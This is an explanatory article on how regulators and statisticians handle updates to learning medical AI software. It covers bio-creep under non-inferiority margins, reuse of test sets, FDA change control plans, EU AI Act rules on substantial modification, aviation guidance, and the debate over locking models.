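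### Twenty updates that each lose half a point

No test can prove that two versions are exactly equal, so a company has to decide how much worse a new version may be and still pass. Statisticians call this allowance the non-inferiority margin. Suppose it is 0.5 percentage points, and the X-ray company compares each version only with the one before it. The second version finds 89.5% of pneumonia cases and passes. The third finds 89% and passes too. After 20 updates the software finds

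90 − 20 × 0.5 = 80

per cent of cases. It has lost ten points without failing a test.

Regulators sometimes require a new drug only to be about as good as an existing one, so they can end up approving a series of drugs, each slightly worse than the last. Researchers who run drug trials call this bio-creep. Feng and colleagues argue that the risk is greater for software because companies can change it quickly and easily.

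They simulated the problem with a model measured by two kinds of accuracy: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it finds, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. The margin was five points on each. Every proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each version. Each change looked like an acceptable trade, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points worse. Under an approval policy that compared each version only with the previous one, sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to 72%.

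The table shows the sensitivity under several policies. The first two results columns give its value at the end of the simulation, and the last gives its average over the whole run.

| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall | Every proposal is much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Not shown | 71.1% | 79.0% |
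| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing each version with the first one is the simplest remedy. It worked well when the proposed updates slowly got worse, but less well in a simulation where their performance rose and fell. The first version in that simulation had a sensitivity of only about 70%, so a later version could lose much of the improvement since then and still pass.

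Feng and colleagues therefore developed a policy that tests each proposal against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and rejects it at the first failure. The policy also limits how many mistakes can accumulate. A test at the usual 5% level may wrongly approve one bad version in 20, which adds up if a company proposes hundreds. The policy instead gives all the tests in a moving window a shared budget,

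α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ 0.2,

where each α is the highest chance that one round of testing will approve a bad version. With 15 rounds in the window, each could have about 0.013 instead of 0.05.

Good versions take longer to pass stricter tests, as the last column shows. When every proposal was a large improvement, the careful policy averaged almost four points less than approving everything, but seven points more than never updating.

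The guarantee also depends on fairly stable conditions. In another simulation, conditions changed so much that sometimes the old versions were better and sometimes the new ones were. The careful policy then approved versions that looked good only briefly, and its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the unchanged first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such methods control errors only if the data keep the same distribution. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which human experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

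### Wearing out a test set

A company that tests every version on the same cases can also mistake luck for progress. Suppose it trains 20 versions that are all truly 90% accurate and tests them on the same 1,000 X-rays. Chance alone moves each score up or down by about one percentage point. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average. If the company keeps choosing the top scorer, its software will gradually adapt to the quirks of those 1,000 X-rays.

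*Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning* (Borfitz, 2019) describes research by Alexej Gossmann of the FDA that found this effect in medical AI. One remedy he tested, called Thresholdout, hides the test cases from the developer. When the developer submits a version, a program compares its scores on the training data and the hidden data. If the scores are close, the program reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a certain amount, it reports the score on the hidden data with random noise added. Gossmann found that this greatly narrowed the gap between reported and true accuracy.

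Fresh cases are better still, but they cost money, and someone has to establish the right answer for each one. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a joint project with the University of California that aimed to approve updates with a reused benchmark, since companies can't always collect a new dataset for every minor change.

A company can keep the same reference version while changing the test set. The X-ray company, for example, can keep a copy of version 1 and run both it and version 20 on this year's patients. It should not compare version 20's new score with version 1's score from years ago, because the patients may have become easier or harder to diagnose since then.

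### Planned changes to American medical devices

American rules on medical software that learns began with a distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it gets the same input and does not change with use, and an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. By this definition, a system with fixed weights isn't necessarily locked. A medical assistant with fixed weights that kept notes might answer the same question differently next month, so it would count as locked only if the notes were considered part of the input.

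Manufacturers generally have to go back to the FDA to change a device after sale, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The 2019 paper proposed that they could agree on some changes with the FDA in advance, and Congress authorised this in 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Such a plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

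In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about the rules, an official described an imaginary device that highlights possible cancer in images taken with the help of a drug. The device's plan allows retraining to make it faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and just as accurate. To use the device with a different dose of the drug, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

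One such update was made to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its makers also had to confirm that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients, and to keep each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, but not both.

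The FDA guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the manufacturer should not release it. The comparison with the original protects against the loss of ten points in 20 updates. But if version 10 is much better than the original, the next 20 versions could each be slightly worse than the one before and still beat the original. A manufacturer could catch this decline by also testing against the best version so far.

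Few devices have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers looked for four elements in each plan, including how the manufacturer would notify users of a change, and found all four in only 72% of the plans. They called the low number of plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, but could not say why manufacturers did not use them more. The plans are optional, and some companies may not expect to retrain their AI.

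The number of devices that learn continuously is probably much smaller, and may be zero. No authorised device appears to be publicly documented as continuing to learn by itself in use. The number can't be inferred from the 43 plans, because a plan can cover anything from an engineer's yearly retraining to constant automatic updates. The FDA says it will consider automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, warns that an authorised plan does not give general permission for autonomous learning.

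### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

The article applies to systems that "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether it covers periodic retraining. A bank that retrains its lending model every year on defaults from loans the model approved can create a feedback loop, but the bank could argue that no version continued to learn after its release.

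The Act also regulates updates. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial.

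This is close to the American approach, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider might write that its model "will adapt to local patients", which could cover almost any change. A more useful plan would name the data the system may learn from, the lowest acceptable accuracy and the reference version.

None of these duties for high-risk systems apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an EU amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

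### Learning in flight

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and then freeze before approval. It excludes systems that keep learning in service, so a manufacturer could not rely on the guidance to certify one.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats them as different safety problems. Under either position, manufacturers can still use data recorded in flight to train a new version on the ground, and the regulator can examine that version before it flies.

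If each aircraft learned separately, an airline with 100 identical planes could end up with 100 different systems. Pilots who move between planes would have to adjust to the differences, and an investigator who examined a crashed plane might learn little about the rest of the fleet.

### The dispute over locking

Patients treated with a locked medical device get the same product that the regulator examined. Because the device does not change, hospitals can compare their results and engineers can reproduce its mistakes. According to Borfitz, Gossmann warned that an adaptive device might get worse without anyone noticing, so that its true performance no longer matched its reported performance. Locking also removes the temptation to change a device for commercial reasons. Manufacturers have sometimes changed products to extend a patent, sell something as new or make comparison harder for competitors,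 as Feng and colleagues note, and such changes are easy to make in software.

The usual argument for allowing updates is that locked models become less accurate over time, as long-term studies of hospital models show, so their reported performance can also become wrong. In one of Feng's simulations, the developer kept retraining the model on new patients, and sensitivity rose to at least 95% under every policy that allowed updates, while the locked model stayed at 57%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of updating because the initial model was trained on only 20 patients, far fewer than a company would normally use.

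In 2019, Boris Babic and other researchers argued in *Science* that the choice between locking an AI system and letting it keep learning was receiving too much attention. Health Data Management summarised the article in *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine*. The researchers wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on planning for future changes. They argued that new types of data or small updates to a model can cause serious mistakes, so regulators should keep checking whether a system is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly.

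They are right that locked models need monitoring too, but this is a weaker reason to plan less. Monitoring finds a bad update only after patients have received its answers, and may find it very late if the disease takes years to diagnose. Tests before release can prevent some of that harm. US policy has since moved towards doing both. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, draft guidance the FDA issued in 2025 discusses plans to monitor devices in use and detect data drift.

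Periodic retraining under an agreed plan is a compromise, because the model can be updated but stays locked between releases. How well this works depends on how fast conditions change. Yearly updates may be enough for a model of heart surgery, where the risk of death falls slowly over a decade. They would be too slow for an X-ray model when a new disease like COVID-19 arrives, but that is also when developers have the fewest reliable cases for testing an update.
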